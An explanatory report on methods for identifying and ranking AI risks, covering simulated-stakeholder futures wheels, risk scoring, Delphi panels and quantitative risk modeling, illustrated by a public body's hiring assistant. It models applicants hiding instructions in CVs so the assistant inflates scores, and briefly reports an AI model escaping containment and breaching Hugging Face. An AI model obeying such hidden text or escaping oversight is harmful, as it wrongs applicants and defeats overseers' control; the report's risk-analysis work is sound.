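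In the job-application case, the middle might read "managers sift applications with the assistant". The first ring might include managers reading fewer applications themselves. In the second, applicants find out and start writing their CVs for the assistant. In the third, CVs become so alike that managers depend even more on the assistant's scores. Few people would think of that last effect if someone simply asked them to list risks.

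Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds. Five teams extended the practitioners' list, and six extended a list of 20 risks from the small-world method. The table gives the average number of risks per team.

| | Practitioners' list | Model's list |
|---|---|---|
| All risks | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
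| Human–computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| AI system failures and limitations | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The teams with the model's list found more indirect effects but not more immediate ones. In their abstract, the researchers single out systemic, human–computer interaction and environmental risks, but the largest increase was in failures of the AI system itself. The figures group environmental risks with socioeconomic ones, so they can't show whether environmental risks increased.

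The researchers also say that the teams with the practitioners' list led only on privacy and security, which is hard to reconcile with the totals. The four categories in the table account for 9.9 of those teams' 15.6 risks, leaving 5.7 outside them, compared with only 2.8 for the teams with the model's list. Unless some risks had no category, the teams with the practitioners' list must also have led in some other category.

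The lists also differed in content and wording. Ten of the model's 20 risks concerned the chatbot's technical abilities, compared with six of the practitioners', which may be why the teams that read the model's list wrote more about system failures. The model's risks were complete sentences, such as "The chatbot might miss signs that a user is in danger or crisis," while the practitioners' list included fragments like "Possibilities of scams." It is easier to work out what happens next from a risk that specifies who does what, and an editor could have rewritten the practitioners' list that way in half an hour. Every team was given a list, so it is unclear whether either list was better than none. No one rated the teams' risks for plausibility.

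### Simulating the wheel for four products

Fröhling and colleagues had language models complete the Futures Wheel by themselves. To test whether the models could anticipate society-wide risks early, when people find it hardest, they chose four products at different points on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where a product at level 2 is only an idea and one at level 9 is in everyday use.

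Six simulated participants worked separately on each wheel. Each had a one- or two-word attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", because in a pilot without attitudes over 90% of the final-ring effects were risks and hardly any were benefits. The model then sorted the effects into risks and benefits and removed duplicates. The researchers repeated this 30 times per product. On average, a wheel for the toy in the table below started with 86 effects and ended with 27 distinct risks. For the griefbot, a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, the average wheel went from 110 effects to 47 risks.

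Seven senior specialists in fields related to the three less mature products reviewed the results and added 19 risks. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Product and readiness level | A risk from the simulation | A risk the specialists added |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot (9) | Social skills weaken across the population | Not covered in the interviews |
| Toy that answers science questions (7) | Children stop questioning what they hear | A child tells the toy about abuse, and no adult finds out |
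| Griefbot (5) | Lawsuits over avatars overload the courts | Griefbots take over funeral arrangements from families |
| App that matches people who want to die with providers (2) | Vulnerable people come under pressure to die | A grey market develops for the drugs |

The experts and laypeople who completed wheels for comparison each worked alone. Without AI help, experts produced 7 to 17 distinct risks per product and laypeople 14 to 20. With an optional AI tool, experts produced 23 to 32. People's risks were also less varied than the simulated ones, and none were political or economic. Raters gave them low scores for novelty but considered them more likely and more severe.

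Experts classed 93% of the simulated risks as systemic. For risks people thought of without AI help, the share was mostly between 12% and 43%, although it reached 100% for the experts' risks from the app. Part of this gap may be due to style. In the last round, the researchers gave the simulated participants a definition of a systemic consequence and told them to describe one. The output is full of words like "global" and "widespread". For example, one entry for the companion chatbot ends with disruption to international digital commerce.

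In the workshops that Govers and colleagues ran, by contrast, the risks people raised were more systemic than the AI tool's. The tool there had different instructions and mostly raised risks about what the model could do, and the participants worked in teams. How systemic a model's suggestions look probably depends heavily on what someone asks it for.

The simulation produced risks for products that barely exist, but these were harder to judge. Raters found the griefbot's risks the most novel and the companion chatbot's the least novel. One specialist considered 58% of the app's risks systemic, while another considered 92% systemic.

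### Why a novel risk may not be a real one

A high novelty rating means that a rater found a risk surprising, as most would find the manager who falls in love with the assistant. In the small-world study, a simulated parent suggested that users might rely on the chatbot so much that their social lives suffer. This risk scored five out of five for novelty, but Zhou and colleagues note that earlier literature describes it, and the practitioners had also listed a version of it.

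The specialists who reviewed the simulated wheels rejected some risks because they saw no believable cause. One asked whether anyone could really trace a "collapse of social cohesion" to griefbots. Fröhling and colleagues respond that people should judge which risks are plausible. They also concede that models recombine what others have already anticipated, so the output doesn't contain true "unknown unknowns". This limitation matters less to an organisation facing a risk that is new only to itself, since it can still learn from what others know.

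Past incidents offer firmer evidence than ratings. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares a product with 2,034 recorded incidents. It looks for similar text and shared features, such as the type of technology, the setting and the users. It then shows the five closest incidents, each with a scenario of how a similar failure could happen in the product. If the public body entered its assistant as a recruitment tool, RiskLens might return a case of biased hiring software, which would at least show that such a failure can happen.

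In pairwise comparisons, a language model rated the tool's choice of incidents above a simpler system's 86.2% of the time. The tool was trained on another model's relevance ratings, so this figure may partly measure agreement between models, although Tang and colleagues checked a sample against human judgments. The 21 people who tried the tool wanted it to account for more factors, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, so the researchers added 13 features. When a risk has no precedent, there is no past incident to match it to, and the organisation still needs a believable route to harm and a prediction it can test.

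### Simulated stakeholders and affected people

A model playing a rejected applicant can produce typical complaints, such as unexplained decisions and bias, because its training data contains thousands of them. But it has no first-hand experience of applying for a job and, like the equality adviser, would probably miss the CV template that confuses the assistant. The specialists' additions suggest that simulations also miss specific situations. Anyone who works with children would recognise the case of a child telling a toy about abuse, but the simulated risks for the same toy mostly concern whole populations.

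Zhou and colleagues accept this objection and warn that simulated stakeholders may be caricatures of marginalised groups. They say organisations should use the tool only to prepare for sessions with real people, and must not give its output to auditors or regulators as stakeholder evidence. They also suggest using the simulation to decide whom to invite. For example, if a simulated mental health advocate is central to severe risks, the organisation has a reason to spend money on recruiting a real one.

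This is a good use of the method even if the simulated risks are wrong. The public body could run only the first two steps, see "rejected applicant" and "disability charity" among the roles, and notice that its workshop included neither. But a busy organisation may treat the simulation as the consultation, because it costs a few pounds and involves no real people who might complain. A warning in a research paper won't prevent that, but a regulator could by asking which real people the organisation spoke to.

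### Blind spots that models share

A model may overlook the same things as the system it assesses, especially if both learned from similar data. Suppose the public body's assistant marks people down for career breaks because it learned from its training data that an unbroken career is normal. A second model with the same assumption might not list this as a risk. These studies can't measure how common this is, because they gave the models only short product descriptions and never the faults of a specific system.

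There is evidence that different models share gaps. Fröhling and colleagues tried three models from two companies, and the output of all three included almost no environmental effects. The specialists quickly thought of one, the electronic waste from discarded toys. GPT-5 produced about 50% more effects than the smaller model chosen for the main study, but it had the same gap. Adding a model from a different company may therefore widen the list of risks less than expected.

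The researchers propose asking for each category of risk by name, giving the model technical documents to work from, and adding roles such as activists and care workers. Asking by name would probably fix the environmental gap, now that someone has noticed it, but it wouldn't help with a category that nobody has thought to name. Zhou and colleagues also told their simulated stakeholders to look for harms specific to their group, and told the copies of the model that merged the lists not to drop minority views. They acknowledge that their choice of prompts and network may still have introduced biases.

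### When to bring the model in

Zhou and colleagues would give people the model's list at the start, so that they don't spend the session on obvious risks. The specialists in the simulated-wheel study also liked having something to react to. Participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops preferred to think for themselves first. An early version of the AI tool interrupted with its own ideas, and they found it intrusive and "patronising". The final version responded only when asked, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it. Teams mostly used it when they were stuck or short of time. They also valued it for grouping similar ideas and finding related incidents.

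A group that knows the work seems better off thinking of risks itself before it sees a model's list, as with a published catalogue. A group that knows little about a product has less to lose from starting with the list, but it will also be worse at spotting bad suggestions. In the kidney-allocation workshops, AI help brought only limited improvements.

The public body could therefore use the model after the silent listing and the what-if questions, while there is still time to question its output. One participant in the chatbot workshops said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

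## Ranking risks with scores and Delphi panels

After its workshops, interviews and use of a language model, the public body could easily have a hundred risks on its register, too many to work on at once. Many organisations shorten such a list by scoring each risk. For questions too large for one organisation, such as which AI risks threaten whole countries, researchers have asked panels of experts to rate the risks. With both methods, the ranking depends heavily on how the scale is defined.

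### Likelihood times impact

In its AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in September 2026, the UK Government tells teams to score the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5. Multiplying the two scores gives a risk score from 1 to 25. The table gives the likelihood bands and three of the toolkit's many measures of impact.

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss | Rise in complaints | Effect on equity and fairness |
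|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under 1% | None |
| 2 | Unlikely: 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 | 1–2% | Slight |
| 3 | Possible: 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 | 2–4% | Noticeable |
| 4 | Likely: 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million | 4–8% | Significant |
| 5 | Almost certain: over 80% | Over £1 million | Over 8% | Severe |

Some impacts, such as lost public trust, have no natural numerical measure, so the team consults experts and stakeholders and agrees on a sensible score. If a risk could have several outcomes, the team can weight them or use the highest impact score.

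The score is quick to work out and easy to explain, but it can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a data leak that costs £5 million and a 60% chance of a delay that costs £100,000. The leak scores 2 for likelihood and the maximum 5 for impact, which multiply to 10. The delay scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, which multiply to 12, so it ranks higher. But the leak's expected cost, its probability multiplied by its cost, is £500,000, compared with £60,000 for the delay.

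The error comes from multiplying ranks. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. In the toolkit's bands for financial loss, it is about 20 times as bad. The numbers 1 to 5 are also arbitrary. If the UK Government had numbered the impact levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the levels would still be in the right order, but the leak would score 32 and the delay 16, reversing their ranking. Because the ranking depends on how the levels are numbered, it is a poor guide to which risk is bigger.

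Bands also lose information. A 6% chance and a 19% chance both score 2 for likelihood, while a rise from 19% to 21% lifts the total score of a risk with the worst impact from 10 to 15. The top impact level has no ceiling, so losses of £1.1 million and £500 million both score 5 for impact. A risk that would destroy the organisation scores only 5 out of 25 if its likelihood is below 5%, the same as an almost certain loss of a few thousand pounds. This may be the most serious flaw for frontier AI, where people consider some of the gravest risks unlikely.

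*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with risk matrices, the grids that organisations use to combine the two scores. The problems include "range compression", when very different risks get the same score, and "risk inversion", when a larger risk scores below a smaller one. Krisper recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

### Expected loss and severity overrides

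The obvious quantitative replacement is the expected loss, which is each possible loss multiplied by its probability and then added up:

$$E = p_1L_1 + p_2L_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the data leak has an 8% chance of costing £1.25 million and a 2% chance of costing £20 million. The expected loss is £100,000 + £400,000 = £500,000, most of which comes from the 2% case. The toolkit's score would be 10 whether or not anyone had considered the £20 million loss.

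Expected loss needs a common unit, though, and there is no agreed price for an interview that a qualified applicant didn't get. It also treats a certain loss of £500,000 and a 1% chance of losing £50 million as equal, even though only the larger loss might close the organisation. The probabilities are still judgements, and a figure in pounds can make them look more reliable than they are.

A less ambitious option is a severity override, which sends every risk that could reach the top impact level to senior decision makers, whatever its score. This corrects the treatment of rare disasters without requiring anyone to say whether the chance is 1% or 3%. But it only works if the top level starts at a sensible threshold. If the threshold is too low, so many risks will qualify that senior staff will stop reading them. The UK Government sets it at a loss of £1 million. *Risk Sources and Risk Management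 Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), which covers general-purpose AI, gives one death or a loss above $10 million as an example.

The easiest improvement is to keep likelihood and impact in separate columns, in ordinary units, and to use their product only for a rough first sort.

### Scoring two risks from the job-application case

The workshop's register includes one risk about applicants with career breaks and another about missing records. Before scoring either, the group has to decide which event the likelihood refers to. In the earlier example where managers used the assistant for 30% of applicants, 54 of 10,000 qualified people wrongly lost an interview in a year. The group could correctly score the likelihood as 1 for a particular applicant losing out, a chance of about 0.5%, or as 5 for at least one applicant losing out, a chance close to 100%.

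For career breaks, the group defines the event as managers wrongly rejecting at least 20 qualified people with career breaks over the next year. Its only evidence is the clerk's impression, so it guesses a probability of 60%, which scores 4. The body would lose hardly any money (1), but the group judges the effect on fairness significant (4). Under the highest-impact rule, the risk scores 4 × 4 = 16.

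For missing records, the group considers it almost certain (5) that at least nine rejected applicants will complain because nobody can explain the decision. Handling the complaints would take about £5,000 of staff time (1). However, the body normally gets 100 complaints a year, so nine more is a rise of 9%, and anything over 8% counts as catastrophic (5). The risk scores 5 × 5 = 25, the highest score possible.

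Nine complaints therefore rank above 20 people losing interviews because they once took time off to raise children or recover from an illness. Weighting the two impacts equally, instead of taking the highest, still puts the complaints first, by 15 to 10. The group could decide that the complaints threshold is unreasonable and change it, but it would then be adjusting the scale to match a judgement it had already made. It might as well write down that a 60% chance of at least 20 people being treated unfairly matters more than nine complaints.

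The body still has a good reason to deal with the records first, although neither score reflects it. Without the records, it can't find out how many people with career breaks its managers have rejected.

### How a Delphi panel works

The group reached its 60% estimate through discussion, so the first person to speak or the most senior person may have determined the figure. In the Delphi method, people make the same kind of judgement without meeting.

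The organiser first chooses the panel and fixes the questions and the scale, preferably after trying them out on a few people. In round 1, everyone answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser then removes the names from the answers and reasons. In round 2, each person sees how the whole panel answered, reads the reasons and may revise their answer. Round 3 repeats this with the new answers. The organiser stops after a set number of rounds, or once people stop changing their answers.

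Suppose the public body ran a Delphi panel on career breaks. The head of HR estimates 10%. The clerk, who might have said nothing in a meeting, estimates 70% and cites the recent shortlists. The head of HR reads the clerk's response without knowing who wrote it and raises their own estimate to 40%.

Anonymity reduces deference to senior people and the pressure to conform. Panellists also write at the same time, which prevents production blocking, as silent listing does in a workshop. The rounds can also show that people only seem to disagree because they estimated different things, such as the risk to a single applicant and the risk across the whole year.

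The method can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares, and it can't make up for the people who aren't on it. Panellists can still see where the majority stands, and some will drift towards it without having a better reason. Agreement in the final round is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. (Some variants, such as the IDEA protocol, don't aim for agreement at all.)

### The 272-expert study

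Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used the method to compare the 24 risk categories in the AI Risk Repository. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds in September, October and November 2025.

To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or a self-nomination form. Nearly half of those who stated their type of employer worked at universities, and only nine people (4%) worked at frontier AI companies. Most of the panel (79%) came from Europe and North America.

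People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend three rounds answering questions about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise and may be especially concerned about those risks. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. This is better than asking for one score, because an expert can put 60 points on moderate harm and 10 on a disaster. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

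| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
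| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level, much like the UK toolkit's highest-impact rule.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

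Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. If the experts who dropped out were less worried than the rest, the final averages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues quote some experts who changed their answers and others who refused to. One raised their severity rating for competition between AI developers after reading other people's comments. Another, who considered everyone vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

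The study doesn't report how far the ratings moved overall, but the data are published, so anyone could check. To save time, later rounds of the survey filled in each expert's previous answers, so an unchanged rating could mean that the expert had reconsidered it and kept it, or had just clicked "next". The examples of feedback suggest that experts saw other people's severity ratings only in round 3, which would have given them one chance to revise their own in response. The feedback included a language model's summary of comments, and at least one expert disputed a claim in that summary.

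### The leading risks

The five risks below had the highest mean severity, where negligible harm counts as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
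| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. With mitigations, each risk's mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of a catastrophic outcome did not fall below 5% for any risk, and it stayed above 10% for five: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

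The order of these five risks means little, because three tie and only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also all overlap. These intervals describe how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they would be just as narrow if the whole field were wrong in the same direction.

Mean severity, like the UK toolkit's score, also has the flaw of doing arithmetic on ranks. Suppose experts split one risk evenly between substantial and severe harm, and give another a 30% chance of minor harm, 20% each of substantial and severe, and 30% of catastrophic. Both risks have a mean of 3.5, but only the second has any chance of catastrophe. In the study, AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above the chance for false information, but a lower mean severity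 kept them out of the top five. For a reader who mostly cares about disasters, the catastrophe column is more useful than the mean.

The chances of catastrophe are also averages, and a few high answers can pull an average up. If eight out of ten experts say 5% and the other two say 85%, the mean is 21% but the median is 5%. The study's experts disagreed sharply about catastrophes. One put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, while the panel's average was about 14%.

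Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they never asked about the risks jointly. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the same disaster could count under several headings, in which case the chance could be as low as 21.5%.

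### What counted as a catastrophe

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the leading results as a 20% chance, within five years, that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people. The experts' threshold for catastrophe was much broader and could be met by deaths, financial losses, or an intangible harm such as a global loss of privacy, so an expert who gave 20% might not have been predicting any deaths.

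The financial threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. Several experts treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years, and some thought that fraud or cyberattacks involving AI had already passed that level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion without any growth or single disaster. Not all of that crime involves AI, but an expert who generously estimated AI's share could rate the losses as catastrophic without expecting them to rise.

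Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each spent a year out of work, that would also be a $100 billion catastrophe, even if AI made most people better off. The definitions don't specify whether to subtract benefits, or whether to compare AI with the human decisions it replaces, which a different expert asked about.

The scale has no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. During a pilot, the researchers raised the lower limit for catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the upper limit for severe loss at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues also doubt that harms at the same level are equally bad. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

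Some categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so the two highest estimates of the chance of catastrophe may partly cover the same events. Other categories are mainly causes of harm. Risk managers would call "competitive dynamics" a risk source, because a company that rushes a release harms people through what the system then does. One expert cited a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot when rating competitive dynamics. Another gave "lack of transparency" a low rating because its consequences belonged under other headings. The two probably agreed on the facts and disagreed only about whether to count a harm under its cause.

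The welfare of AI systems didn't fit at all, because none of the ten kinds of harm included harm to an AI. The researchers left it out of their main charts and asked readers not to take its low rating to mean that it doesn't matter.

### What the mitigation figures can support

The largest falls under pragmatic mitigations, of eight to ten percentage points, were for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, and AI systems with conflicting goals. Saeri and colleagues say that work on these risks may already have started, or that they may have fallen further because they started higher, so the larger falls don't necessarily mean that these risks are the most treatable.

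The experts may also have imagined different policies, because the researchers kept the description short to avoid steering them. One thought that much of the risk reduction would come from slowing AI down and forcing companies to improve their security. Another objected to the phrase "cost-effective", arguing that nobody economises on safety in nuclear power. One expert noticed that ratings typically shifted by about five points and wondered how much of this reflected a preference for round numbers. Rating both scenarios may also have encouraged the experts to report a difference, since few people would say that a sensible effort to reduce a risk has no effect. The ratings indicate that the experts expected some benefit from mitigation and considered it insufficient, but they don't measure what any particular policy would achieve.

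### Scattered top-three choices

The researchers also let everyone choose up to three risks that concerned them most, from all 24 and regardless of expertise. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%. Power centralisation got 23.5%, disinformation and influence 22.1%, and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities 21.6% each. If people had each picked three at random, every risk would have got 12.5%, so there is a pattern, but almost three-quarters of the experts left out even the favourite. (The percentages fit a total of 213 people better than 272, so most of those who had dropped out probably didn't answer.)

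Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick whatever is most prominent outside their own field, or may care about things that the severity scale doesn't measure. An institution would get different lists from the same panel depending on whether it asked what experts worry about or what they expect to happen.

### Much lower forecasts from another panel

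The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi panel's figure of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 70 times as high.

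But the institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. That is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, and financial losses or lost privacy would not count, however large. LEAP's catastrophes are therefore a very small subset of the Delphi study's, so the two panels could agree completely and still produce these figures.

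LEAP also asked about a smaller event, which makes a better comparison.

| | Delphi study | LEAP, catastrophe | LEAP, smaller event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or a comparable intangible harm | Over 10% of humanity dies | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| Cause | One of 24 categories of AI risk | Any AI cause | Any AI cause |
| Figure reported | Average of specialists | Median expert | Median expert |
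| Result | 21.5% by 2030 for the highest category | 0.3% by 2030 | 62% by 2050 |

The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a one-in-four chance that the smaller event happens by 2031, a figure that seems to assume the event happens by 2050. If so, the overall chance by 2031 is 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%. Combining medians like this is rough, but it brings LEAP's figure close to the Delphi panel's.

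Some difference probably remains. LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths and can have any AI cause, so it should be more likely than a Delphi catastrophe from one category. But LEAP's figure is slightly lower, which suggests that the Delphi panel was more pessimistic, or that it counted accumulated losses and intangible harms that LEAP's single-event question excludes. LEAP's use of medians would also lower its figure if a few experts gave very high answers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require asking both panels identical questions.

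Risk estimates also depend on how fast experts assume AI will advance. LEAP's median expert gave the larger catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly. The Delphi study's business-as-usual scenario didn't specify a speed, so each expert had to assume one. The experts finished answering in November 2025, so their answers don't account for later events. An OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face shortly before Axios reported the study's results in July 2026.

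Saeri and colleagues are careful to describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, and to note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. It is therefore odd that they then say a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. The two frameworks they cite come from US agencies that manage dams, where engineers have data on past failures. A limit written for that kind of estimate is not enough to decide how to respond to an average of opinions. Even if the true figures were ten times lower, though, a 2% chance of a million deaths would still be alarming.

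### Why one organisation can't copy a global ranking

If the public body replaced its own scores with the Delphi panel's, competitive dynamics would go near the top of its register, even though the body can't slow down a race between AI developers. Discrimination is the main danger in the job-application case, but it would rank below competitive dynamics because it is outside the panel's top five.

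The two lists measure harm at different scales. The Delphi experts considered harm to the whole world, and their worst level starts at $100 billion. The UK toolkit's worst level starts at £1 million, a loss that could seriously disrupt a department's year but is too small to register on the experts' scale. The global total is also a poor guide to exposure in a particular place. One expert assigned a 70% probability to substantial harm from discrimination and 30% to severe harm, partly because of biased AI in hiring. A public body's share of that harm depends on whether its own managers read the job applications.

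A global score can also hide who is harmed. The experts considered AI users and people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable, but expected developers and governments to do most to address the risks. One expert complained that the survey's categories did not single out the person "who doesn't get hired because of bias". People in that position also have no say in the public body's register unless someone invites them.

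The study is more useful to the body as a list of prompts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the study team, concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks as AI becomes part of important decisions. The body could take each of the 24 categories and ask how it might affect the hiring process. Even "Weapons and cyberattacks" is relevant, as the instruction hidden in a CV shows. The body would then estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk itself.

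Risk scores from individual institutions can't simply be combined into a global ranking. An employer that wrongly denies interviews to 54 applicants a year may reasonably put other problems first. But if a thousand employers use the same assistant in the same way, they wrongly deny 54,000 interviews a year, and some people will be rejected repeatedly for the same gap in their CV. No single employer's risk register would show the total or the repeated rejections.

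## Estimating the probability of a single risk

In the job-application case, the group put the chance of at least 20 wrongful rejections of people with career breaks at 60% because that felt about right. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed had to make the same kind of intuitive judgement about whole categories of risk. A single guess is hard to check or improve, because nobody can tell which part of it is wrong. Risk analysts therefore often split a risk into parts, ask several people about each part and combine the answers. The result is still a judgement, but anyone who disagrees can point to the part they would change.

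### Splitting a scenario into steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to do this for AI. They developed it at SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. They calculate a risk by multiplying how often someone or something sets off a chain of events, the chance that the whole chain then happens, and the harm at the end. When the danger is deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of people who might try and the number of attempts each makes in a year:

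$$R = A \times n \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k) \times D$$

*A* is the number of people, *n* is the number of attempts each person makes, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the chances of success at each step, and *D* is the harm from one successful attempt.

The job-application workshop found a risk that fits this formula, which is that applicants hide instructions to the assistant in their CVs. Suppose 50 people a year try it, and each applies for two posts. An attempt has to get through three steps:

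1. The hidden text reaches the assistant when a manager pastes in the application (80%).
2. The assistant obeys the text and inflates the score (30%).
3. The manager shortlists the applicant without noticing (50%).

The chance of getting through all three is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%, so 100 attempts lead to 12 successes. If each success takes an interview from a stronger applicant, 12 people a year lose out.

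Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, the 30% is the chance that the assistant obeys hidden text once it has received it. An expert who reads it as the overall chance that a hidden instruction works will count the first step twice.

When a scenario has more than one route to the same harm, the analyst works out the chance that every route fails and subtracts it from one. If the first trick had a 12% chance of working and a second had an independent 5% chance, an applicant who tried both would have a 1 − (0.88 × 0.95), or about 16%, chance of success.

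Splitting a risk into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where a safeguard would help most. But Murray and colleagues warn that a list of explicit steps leaves out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same small step, in which case the combined figure corresponds to no scenario that any of them had in mind. Murray and colleagues therefore leave a step whole when there is data on how often it succeeds but not on why.

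They apply the formula twice, first to the risk without AI and then to the risk with it, and call the difference uplift. The first estimate relies on incident reports and past frequencies, and an outside expert reviews it. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, they falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending all 12 to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three false ones. The test involved one reviewer on one occasion, but any organisation could copy it.

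### The IDEA protocol and interval questions

Someone still has to supply the 30% estimate. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a first estimate alone. The group then discusses these estimates, each expert makes a second one, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. As in the Delphi method, experts can revise their estimates, but they talk to each other directly and nobody asks them to agree. The discussion is for sharing evidence and settling what the question means.

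For each question, an expert gives four answers. The public body might ask its IT officer about the second step like this:

- What is the lowest plausible chance that the assistant obeys a hidden instruction?
- What is the highest plausible chance?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you that the true figure lies between your lowest and highest?

This format is supposed to reduce overconfidence, since anyone who has to name a highest plausible value must consider how their best guess could be too low. The last question makes the ranges comparable. Without it, one expert might give a range they were almost certain about, and another a range with an even chance of being wrong.

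The range describes the expert's uncertainty about the rate, not the chance variation between attempts, which would remain even if everyone knew the rate was exactly 30%.

### Beta distributions and Monte Carlo simulation

Suppose the IT officer answers 15%, 50% and 30%, with 80% confidence. The analyst now looks for a curve that matches these answers. A Beta distribution suits a probability because it covers only the values from 0 to 1 and can lean to either side:

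$$f(p) \propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The numbers α and β set the curve's position and width. Its peak is at (α − 1) ÷ (α + β − 2), so α = 4 and β = 8 put the peak at 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, which is the officer's best guess. About 82% of the area under this curve lies between 15% and 50%, close to the 80% the officer gave.

The curve's average is α ÷ (α + β), or 33%. This is higher than the best guess of 30% because the curve has a longer tail on the right. Using the average instead raises the expected number of lost interviews from 12 to about 13. The gap is small here, but it can grow when several factors have long tails.

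The number of attempts can be far larger than 1, so Murray and colleagues model it with a different distribution, the PERT, which is a Beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*, with a most likely value *m*. Its average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6. For example, a minimum of 20 attempts, a most likely value of 100 and a maximum of 400 give an average of about 137.

Multiplying whole curves together by hand is hard, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each curve, with likelier values coming up more often, multiplies the values and records the result. It then does this thousands of times. Three draws might look like this:

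| Attempts | Text reaches the assistant | Assistant obeys | Manager doesn't notice | Interviews lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 20% | 40% | 4 |
| 110 | 80% | 35% | 60% | 18 |
| 180 | 85% | 45% | 70% | 48 |

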